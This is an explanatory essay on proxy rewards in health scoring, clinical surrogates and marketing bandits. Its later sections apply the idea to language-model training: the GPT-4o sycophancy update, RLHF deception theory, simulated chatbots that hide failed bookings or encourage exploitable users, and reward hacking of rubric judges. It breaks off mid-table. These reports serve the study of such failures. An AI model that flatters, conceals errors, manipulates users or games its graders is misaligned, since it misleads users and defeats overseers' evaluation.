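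A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems want to give places to the patients who would benefit most, and they assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Suppose the programme would reduce one patient's expected hospital admissions from 2 to 1.9 and another's from 1 to 0.5. The first patient is sicker, but the second benefits five times as much. To learn who benefits, a health system would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, preferably after assigning places at random.

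### Scores and oversight since 2019

Later papers give developers ways to look for this fault. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a method called AEquity to the cost data from the 2019 study. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, was enough to choose the least biased of the three targets.

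In 2020, Congress asked a federal research agency to review health algorithms based on race and ethnicity, as *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts. A review that checked only whether an algorithm used race as an input would have missed the care-management score, which did not use race.

None of this shows how many health systems have stopped ranking patients by cost. The practice was standard when Obermeyer and colleagues wrote. They cite a Society of Actuaries evaluation that judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

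Retraining such a score could entrench the error. Zhao warns that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit observed in its records, which then seems to justify giving it less. Care management also raises some costs, such as primary care and help at home, so patients in the programme may look more expensive the next year than patients left out.

### When a proxy can replace a late outcome

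Medical researchers face a similar choice when a trial would take years to show whether a treatment prevents deaths. They sometimes measure an earlier result, called a *surrogate*, such as blood pressure. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set a demanding standard. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His central criterion is

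P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

Here, A is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome. Once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment must not help us predict the outcome any better. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, and the treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

Suppose 80% of patients whose blood pressure is under control after three months stay out of hospital for the next year, compared with 60% of the others. A care programme raises the share with controlled pressure from 50% to 70%. If Prentice's criterion holds, the share who stay out of hospital rises from 70% to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%.

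Now suppose the programme controls blood pressure with a drug that damages some patients' kidneys, so that only 72% of its patients with controlled pressure stay out of hospital, instead of 80%. The overall share is then 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 60, or about 68%, which is worse than before the programme. The criterion fails because patients with the same blood pressure have different chances of staying out of hospital depending on their treatment. The care-management score fails a similar test, with race in place of treatment, because patients with the same costs differ in health by race.

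The criterion is hard to check. Researchers need earlier data that include the treatment, the surrogate and the late outcome, so they must wait for the outcome at least once. A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another with different side effects. Assigning the drug at random also doesn't randomize the resulting blood pressure, so patients who respond well may have been healthier from the start, which can distort the comparison.

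Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome:

index = E[Y | S₁, S₂, …, X]

where X is what researchers knew about each person beforehand. They estimate the index from older records that include the late outcome, then compare its average for treated and untreated people in a new experiment. For example, a hospital might use two signs at three months, controlled blood pressure and no emergency visits, to predict admissions over two years:

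| Signs at three months | Admitted within two years, in old records | Patients under usual care | Patients in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| One good | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| Neither good | 40% | 30% | 15% |

The predicted admission rate is 23% under usual care and 18% in the programme, so the hospital can estimate a fall of five percentage points without waiting two years. The estimate requires three main assumptions:

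- The hospital assigned patients to the programme at random, or in a way that its data fully account for.
- The two signs capture the programme's whole effect on admissions. The kidney-damaging drug would break this assumption. Adding a kidney test to the index might restore it.
- The signs predict admissions as well now as they did in the old records. A new rule about whom to admit could break this one.

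In a *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate, and people with a better surrogate tend to have better outcomes, but the treatment makes outcomes worse. This happened in the kidney example and in the trials that the sepsis system's designers cited, where treatments improved blood pressure or oxygen levels but reduced survival.

*Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) describes three causes. The treatment may, like the drug, do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Another factor, such as general fitness, may improve both the surrogate and the outcome, so they rise together even if the surrogate doesn't affect the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in people for whom it matters little and worsen it in people for whom it matters a lot. Designers have to rule out all three before they can infer from a better surrogate that the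 treatment helps.

A reward must meet a stricter standard than a surrogate endpoint in a trial of one drug, because a proxy that overstates the value of even one action can lead to a bad policy.

### A proxy that ranks five messages backwards

In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a surrogate paradox. They work at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, and studied bandit algorithms that choose which marketing message to send each user. The business wants *conversions*, such as purchases or bookings, but these can come weeks after a message, so the algorithm learns from a proxy available soon after sending.

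Their simulated messages have true conversion rates evenly spaced from 10% to 30%. The proxy for a user who receives message a is

r = Y + b(a) + ε

where Y is the outcome, b(a) is a bonus that depends only on the message, and ε is random noise. The worst message gets the largest bonus. In practice, such a bonus might come from a message that attracts clicks from people who don't intend to buy anything. With bonuses chosen here for illustration, five messages look like this:

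| Message | Conversion rate | Bonus | Average proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 15% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C | 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| D | 25% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| E | 30% | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Ignoring noise, every user who converts has a proxy of at least 1, and every user who doesn't has a proxy of at most 0.4, so the proxy reliably distinguishes the two groups. But the average proxy ranks the messages in the reverse order of their conversion rates, because the bonus falls by 0.10 from each message to the next while the conversion rate rises by only 0.05. If the bonus fell by only 0.02, the average proxy would rank the messages correctly.

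Lee and colleagues measured this with rank correlation, which is +1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. In their test, the correlation was +0.77 across users and −1.0 across messages. The policy with the highest proxy value sent the worst message, which converts 10% of users. That is 50% worse than choosing messages at random, which converts 20%, and 67% worse than always sending the best message.

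For comparison, they reversed the bonuses so that the best message received the largest. The correlation across users barely changed, at +0.80, but the correlation across messages rose to +1.0 and the policy found the best message. A team that checked only the correlation across users could hardly have told the harmful proxy from the good one.

They had built the paradox into the simulation, so they also looked for it in public data on forests. The task was to choose which of seven forest types covered a piece of land, and the proxy was a classifier's confidence in each type. Developers often give rare types extra weight when they train a classifier. Without this weighting, the policy was 50% more accurate than always choosing the most common type. With the strongest weighting, it was 83% less accurate, and the rank correlation across types fell from +1.0 to −0.82.

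The check across actions detected the problem late. At a moderate adjustment, the correlation across types was still +0.21, even though the policy was already 27% less accurate than always choosing the most common type. A proxy can rank most actions in roughly the right order and still lead to a poor policy.

### Five checks before a live test

Lee and colleagues propose a screen for such systems. Its first step is the check across actions, which uses records of messages sent at random.

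| Step | What the team checks | Mistake it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Messages with a higher average proxy also have a better average outcome | Training the system to prefer the worst messages |
| Need for personalization | Choosing for each user beats sending everyone the best message | Running a complex system for no gain |
| Learnability | The proxy differs between messages and arrives often enough to learn from | Choosing a reward that teaches too slowly |
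| Sound estimates | Error margins suit the method and the amount of usable data | Trusting a precise but wrong number |
| Delay | The test allows time for the proxy and the outcome to arrive | Judging the system too early |

The second step should compare the personalized policy with the best single message, not just with random choice. In one simulation, all users responded to the messages in the same way, so personalization could not help. The personalized policy still beat random choice by 11.6% because it avoided the poor messages, but it did no better than the best single message. That message was hard to identify, since in 31% of runs the one that looked best in the training data was not the best in the evaluation data.

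For the third step, the researchers gave a bandit two rewards that favoured the same message. One was available every time and the other only 10% of the time. The rewards came out equal when the researchers evaluated the finished policies on old records. When they replayed the records step by step, so that the bandit learned as it would in use, the more frequent reward led by 50 percentage points early on.

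The fourth step is off-policy evaluation. If a company chose among five messages at random, a new policy that always picks one message per user will match only about a fifth of the records. Estimates can then look more certain than they are. In a test on real clicks from a fashion website, one method put the click rate between 0.438% and 0.474%, but the true rate was 0.420%.

The fifth step adds up the waiting time:

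time to a clear result ≈ delay of the proxy + time to learn + delay of the outcome

A larger audience can shorten only the middle term. In a simulation where the reward was delayed by 14 days, the bandit did not settle on a policy within 60 days.

A clearly negative correlation across messages is a reason to stop, but passing the alignment check justifies only a live test. Lee and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, because a handful of messages and one set of records can't support them. Passing is also a weaker standard than Prentice's criterion. It provides little evidence about a sixth message written next month, and a proxy that ranks messages correctly on average may rank them wrongly for some group of users. Lee and colleagues advise repeating the check, since the relationship between proxy and outcome can drift.

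### Evidence from a live marketplace

Lee and colleagues applied the screen to records from a large marketplace that had sent about five push notifications at random over several weeks. The system in use learned from a same-day signal. Users with a higher signal were more likely to convert, but messages with a higher signal tended to be followed by fewer conversions over 30 days, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The correlation became positive when the signal was measured over a longer period.

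With only five messages, this is weak evidence. If the proxy and the conversion rate were unrelated, their rank correlation would still be −0.8 or lower one time in 15. The interval around the estimate was also wide. The researchers therefore call the result directional, meaning that it suggests the direction of the relationship but doesn't establish it. They still recommended dropping the same-day signal.

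The marketplace then ran a new test with a reward chosen by the screen. A one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days, as the earlier analysis had predicted. But the messages performed so similarly that the 25-day ranking was uncertain. The new system produced no overall business gain, which the researchers attribute to the similarity of the messages in the segment that produced most conversions. In the one segment where messages clearly differed, the trained policy did 43% better than random assignment. That result came from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

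The marketplace did not compare the old and new rewards directly. To do so, it could randomly assign each user to a bandit trained on one reward or the other, and count conversions after 30 days.

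## A chatbot update trained on users' approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, which is a proxy for whether the answer helped.

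Chatbots tended to tell users what they wanted to hear even before this update, and researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by asking them to comment on arguments, poems and mathematics. The assistants consistently adjusted their comments to the user's stated preferences, even though those preferences did not affect the quality of the text.

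OpenAI published a short account of the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

### How the rewards combine

OpenAI first trains its chat models to imitate good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

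The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

OpenAI has not given its formula or weights in either account, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose a user asks about a risky business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.7. If the primary reward has a weight of 1, the flattering answer has the higher total whenever the weight on approval exceeds 0.5, because its 0.4-point lead on approval then adds more to the total than the frank answer's 0.2-point lead on the primary reward.

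OpenAI tests many changes separately and then combines them. The April update also changed how the model used memory (details from a user's earlier conversations) and added fresher data. Suppose that approval has a weight of 0.4 and that memory helps the model tailor its flattery, which raises the approval score of the flattering answer from 0.7 to 0.9:

| Changes in the update | Total for the frank answer | Total for the flattering answer |
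|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Approval reward only | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Each change does well when tested alone, but together they give flattery the higher reward. This matches OpenAI's suspicion that the changes looked beneficial individually but together made the model sycophantic.

### What the tests showed before launch

OpenAI tested the new model with questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

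OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But these tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test counted approval, as the new reward did, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would pass.

Expert testers talked to the model before launch, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the second account, considers the decision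 the biggest mistake of the launch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began rolling back fully to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These plans date from the week after the withdrawal and are not evidence that the changes worked.

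### What OpenAI established

OpenAI established that the update made the model more sycophantic, that the training had included the new reward, and that its tests had missed the problem. It was less certain about the cause. It "believes" that the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

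Withdrawing the update removed all its changes at once, so it could not show what the approval reward did. To find that out, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differed only in that reward and compare their answers.

It is also unclear how new the reward was. In its first account, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models. In the second, it said that the April update introduced an additional reward based on them. Willison was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected the ratings for years, had apparently not used them this way before.

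### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta ran a cleaner comparison using a different kind of approval, the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of Meta AI can attach to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on this reaction. Only about 0.1% of answers receive a heart, so the researchers trained a reward model, which scores answers, to predict the probability of one. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions.

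| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye to people who had not finished, sometimes several times in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is a serious flaw in an adviser, which needs to learn about a person's situation before recommending anything.

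The 28% increase is a rise from about 1,000 hearts per million answers to 1,280. The moderate version's gain is much less certain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to almost 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have sent several. The fall in helpfulness is a fall in the reward model's scores, which do not measure what happened to users.

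Han and colleagues found that their reward model predicted approval well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Predicting approval more accurately would not fix this, just as predicting cost more accurately would not fix the care-management score.

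### Why approval is partially observed

A user usually rates an answer soon after reading it. Someone who asks about chest pain and receives a reassuring reply may feel relieved and click thumbs-up before anyone knows whether the pain was harmless. The user may also lack the knowledge to check the answer. When a chatbot searches the web or uses a booking system, the user typically sees only the chatbot's summary, not the results themselves.

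An adviser's answer can also change what the user expects to happen, so a chatbot can raise its rating by making a bad investment sound safe. In intensive care, by contrast, a dosing system cannot improve a patient's blood test by describing the patient optimistically. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the value a person expects after a conversation, which training on immediate ratings rewards, from the value estimated from what is likely to happen.

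### How beliefs turn into ratings

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what a system learns from ratings like these. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of trajectories and the training procedure infers a reward from their choices.

Let G(τ) be the true return of a trajectory τ, and let O(τ) be the part of it that the rater sees. Several trajectories may look the same to the rater, who assigns each possible one, τ′, a probability B(τ′ | O(τ)). The return that the rater credits to the trajectory is the average over these possibilities:

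G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) × G(τ′)

The rater chooses between two trajectories according to the formula that Tan and colleagues used to compare hospital stays, with β × G_obs in place of the total reward. A larger β means the rater chooses the better-looking trajectory more consistently. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so with enough comparisons it learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. The trained policy maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the trajectories it produces, rather than J, the average of G.

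### An adviser's choice with numbers

Suppose a chatbot advises people with heart conditions on travel insurance. It reads the terms of the cheapest policy on sale, which cover the user's condition in 80% of cases. It could answer in three ways:

- *Plain*: It recommends the insurance in one line if the condition is covered and warns the user if not.
- *Concealing*: It gives the one-line recommendation in every case.
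- *Exhaustive*: It gives the plain answer and explains every relevant clause, which costs the user 2 points' worth of time.

Before subtracting that cost, a user with suitable insurance gains 10 points, a user who receives a warning gains 0, and a user who unknowingly buys useless insurance loses 10. The plain adviser has a true average return of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The concealing adviser has 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and the exhaustive one has 8 − 2 = 6.

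A user who sees only the one-line recommendation can't tell whether it is true. If they think it is true with probability b, they value it at 10b − 10(1 − b) = 20b − 10. The clauses in the exhaustive answer remove this doubt.

| Way of answering | True average return | Return credited by a trusting user (b = 0.95) | Return credited by a suspicious user (b = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
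| Concealing | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Exhaustive | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An adviser trained on these ratings will hide problems from trusting users and overwhelm suspicious users with clauses. The plain answer is best for both groups, but no value of b gives it the highest credited return.

This also happens in a single comparison. When the insurance excludes the user's condition, a trusting user values the false recommendation at 9 and the warning at 0. With β = 0.2, that user prefers the false recommendation 86% of the time, while a user who knew the terms would prefer the warning 88% of the time.

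### Why one of the two failures must occur

Lang and colleagues prove that the two failures in this example are the only ways for such training to go wrong in their model. They define the overestimation error E⁺ as the amount by which a rater overrates a trajectory, and the underestimation error E⁻ as the amount by which the rater underrates it. Each is zero when the other applies, so G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over all the trajectories that a policy π produces gives

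J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Now compare the trained policy, π_obs, with a truly best policy, π*. Suppose π* does not maximise J_obs and π_obs does not maximise J. Then π_obs has the higher J_obs and the lower J, so the gap between J_obs and J must be larger for π_obs. Substituting the errors for the gaps gives

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If the bracket with Ē⁺ is positive, raters overrate the trained policy by more than they overrate the best one, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. If the bracket with Ē⁻ is positive, raters underrate the trained policy by less than they underrate the best one, but its true return is lower. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification* and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

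In the insurance example, concealment raises the trusting user's average overestimation from 0 to 3.8 points. The exhaustive answer cuts the suspicious user's average underestimation from 6.4 points to 0, but its actual value is 2 points lower.

The proof assumes that each trajectory always looks the same to the rater, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that raters correctly average over their beliefs. Real people are less consistent, but Lang and colleagues don't expect this to improve matters. A thumbs-up also rates one answer instead of comparing two, but it depends on the user's beliefs in the same way.

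### Advice to simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel.

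In another task, users described temptations such as drugs, violence or theft, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little, because the tests did not resemble the conversations in which the harmful advice appeared.

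The researchers wrote these users to be exploitable, so the results don't measure how many real people would reward such advice. They show that a model can learn in training to single out a small exploitable group without anyone intending it, and that average ratings or general tests can miss the harm.

*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts medical tests in which finished models also gave way to pressure. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that language models comply with illogical medical requests, and Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that they lose correct beliefs under escalating clinical pressure. Many models give in at the first objections in a medical conversation. Fabricated sources make models more sycophantic when they accompany the question, but less so when they follow the model's answer. Some models that read medical images also let a user's authority override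 what the image shows. None of these results shows how much of the behaviour comes from training on users' approval.

The evidence on personal advice relates more directly to the reward. At Meta, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. After the April update, OpenAI wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

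### Asking for ratings later

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A rating given later can reflect more of what followed an answer, but it brings back the credit assignment problem, since the user may have read fifty answers by then. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict from an answer than hearts are.

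Continued use is another proxy. In Meta's data, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still using the chatbot in the second week. Some of those users may have come back for useful answers and others for flattering ones.

A delay can even make the reward worse if it ends at the wrong moment. In a third task, Williams and colleagues simulated people who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead gave higher ratings because they rated the chatbot after the initial pleasure but before the harm, so it learned to leave out the risks. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, but the same could happen with a speculative investment that rises for a month before it collapses.

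### Rating after the outcome

Liang and colleagues tested a more direct fix, showing raters the outcome before they rate. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the full table of features. In standard training, a simulated shopper rated the conversation after deciding what to buy. In the alternative, called hindsight simulation, the shopper learned whether the product met the requirement before rating the conversation.

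The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. True utility was 0 if a person bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product earned the maximum score of 1.

| Ratings used in training | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
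|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, shoppers rated the two chatbots almost equally. An A/B test based on immediate ratings would therefore have missed that one chatbot left its users worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution.

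This is good evidence that the timing of ratings matters, but the task was unusually easy to check. A language model supplied the training ratings and simulated the outcomes, and each outcome depended on a requirement that the shopper could verify. Shoppers in the study who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so they would not have known to lower it if a chatbot had talked them out of a suitable purchase. The chatbot in the booking task could avoid low ratings in the same way, by discouraging people from travelling.

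For advice about health or savings, the real outcome may take years to appear, so training would depend on the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that even a flawed simulator removes the incentive to mislead, provided its forecast does not depend on what the chatbot told the user. But the simulator's mistakes still affect which advice earns a reward. For example, if it underestimates a drug's side effects, training will favour advice to take the drug.

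### Better-informed raters

Raters could also see more information when they rate, such as the insurance terms, the tool's error message, or a specialist's rubric listing what a good answer must contain. In the insurance example, a rater who knew the terms would score each way of answering by its true return and prefer the plain one.

Checking the terms takes time, so designers might ask only some raters to do it. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing expensive, fully informed ratings with cheaper ones. Suppose a share q of raters know the terms and the rest are trusting users. If training averages their values, a false recommendation scores −10q + 9(1 − q) = 9 − 19q, compared with 0 for a warning. The warning scores higher only if q exceeds 9/19, or about 47%. If only one rater in ten knew the terms, the designers would have to give that rater's values more than eight times the weight of anyone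 else's for the warning to score higher.

Another option is to keep the same raters but give the training procedure information about what they can see and believe. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated tests, in which an assistant installed software and could hide error messages or print long logs. Standard training never produced the best policy. The corrected version produced it in three of the four tests, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

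The correction can fail because different preferences may produce the same ratings. The trusting user's value of 9 for a one-line recommendation is 95% of 10 plus 5% of −10. Someone who valued suitable and useless insurance at 9 points each would give the same rating. Even if b were known exactly, a training procedure could not infer from these ratings that the user minds being misled. The correction also requires designers to know what each rater believes, which was possible here only because the raters were simulated.

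Williams and colleagues tried using a separate, stronger language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the stronger model was less likely to flag as harmful.

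## Medical answers graded against rubrics

Researchers can train a language model to answer medical questions by grading its answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular question. Physicians or language models write the criteria and give each one a weight. A second language model, the *judge*, reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The reward is the weighted sum of these marks. Rubrics are useful because many medical questions have no single right answer that a program could check, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether an answer was right.

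HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) has 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria that physicians wrote. Researchers use it to train and test models.

### How a checklist becomes a reward

The usual formula is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. Criteria that describe things to avoid have negative weights, which the sum in the denominator leaves out.

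In a training question from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. The table shows four of the 32 criteria in its rubric, applied to two invented answers. The short answer sends the user to an emergency department and lists signs of internal bleeding. The long answer repeats the user's story and explains several possible causes, but never mentions the warning signs.

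| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists concrete urgent warning signs | 10 | Met | Unmet |
| Avoids a single certain diagnosis | 9 | Met | Met |
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | Unmet | Met |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain as a common injury | 7 | Unmet | Met |
| Reward | | 19/34 = 0.56 | 24/34 = 0.71 |

If the rubric had only these four criteria, a weight above 15 for the warning signs would give the short answer the higher score. But the weights in the full rubric add up to 233, so an answer that met every criterion except the warning signs would score 0.96.

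The experiments in this section all train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If a rubric gives similar points for a reminder to drink water and for recognising an emergency, training will favour the reminder, because it is easy to add to any answer, while recognising an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack.

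*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this incentive before training any model. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points that a simple paraphrase added.

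### Four experiments from 2026

Four papers published between May and October 2026 compared rubric rewards with a separate measure of quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak judge with a strong one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge known biases and showed that the model learned to exploit them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed how the rubric points add up. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether judges notice when required content is missing.

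| Study | Model trained | Judge that gave the reward | Separate measure | Where they came apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, with checks on 14B and 32B versions | GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Three stronger judges, with and without the rubric | With the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-27B plus a planted bonus | The same judge without the bonus, and HealthBench | The reward rose while the score without the bonus stalled or fell |
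| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-4B and 8B | Doubao-mini | Physician criteria kept out of training, marked by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and the score on the physician criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0 (4B model) |
| Fan and Yoon | Qwen3-8B in the test of the reward | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini | Three stronger judges | The reward rose while the panel's score fell |

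Two faults can produce these gaps. The judge may give credit for something the answer doesn't contain. For example, it might accept "see a doctor if you feel worse" as a list of urgent warning signs. Or the rubric may leave out something important or give it too little weight. If an answer recommends a risky and unnecessary test and no criterion penalizes that, even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will not lower the reward.

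### Judges that credit missing content

Fan and Yoon describe a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

To see how common such errors are, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that a particular criterion required. Two judge models still gave credit, GPT-4o-mini in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, they still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content lowered these rates by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did. The test assumes that GPT-5.5 deleted everything relevant,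 since a leftover phrase could justify some of the credit.

One false credit can change what the model learns. If the judge wrongly credited the long answer in the example with listing warning signs, its reward would rise from 0.71 to 1. If three other answers in its group averaged 0.80, the error would move the long answer from below the group's average to above it. Training would then make the answer more likely rather than less.

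Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this problem grows during training. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. In the medical run, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The two judges had looked much closer on the untrained model's answers, where GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B about 5%. With GPT-4o-mini, the 14B and 32B models showed the same rise as the 7B model.

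The 53,447 false credits in their medical and science runs fall into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a requirement, when it only implied something it had to state explicitly, or when it made a related point instead of the exact one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

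The experiment by Wang and colleagues isolates single biases. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. When they trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, it learned to exploit three of the four biases they tried:

| Planted bias | Step at which exploitation began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
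| Blessing phrases | 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

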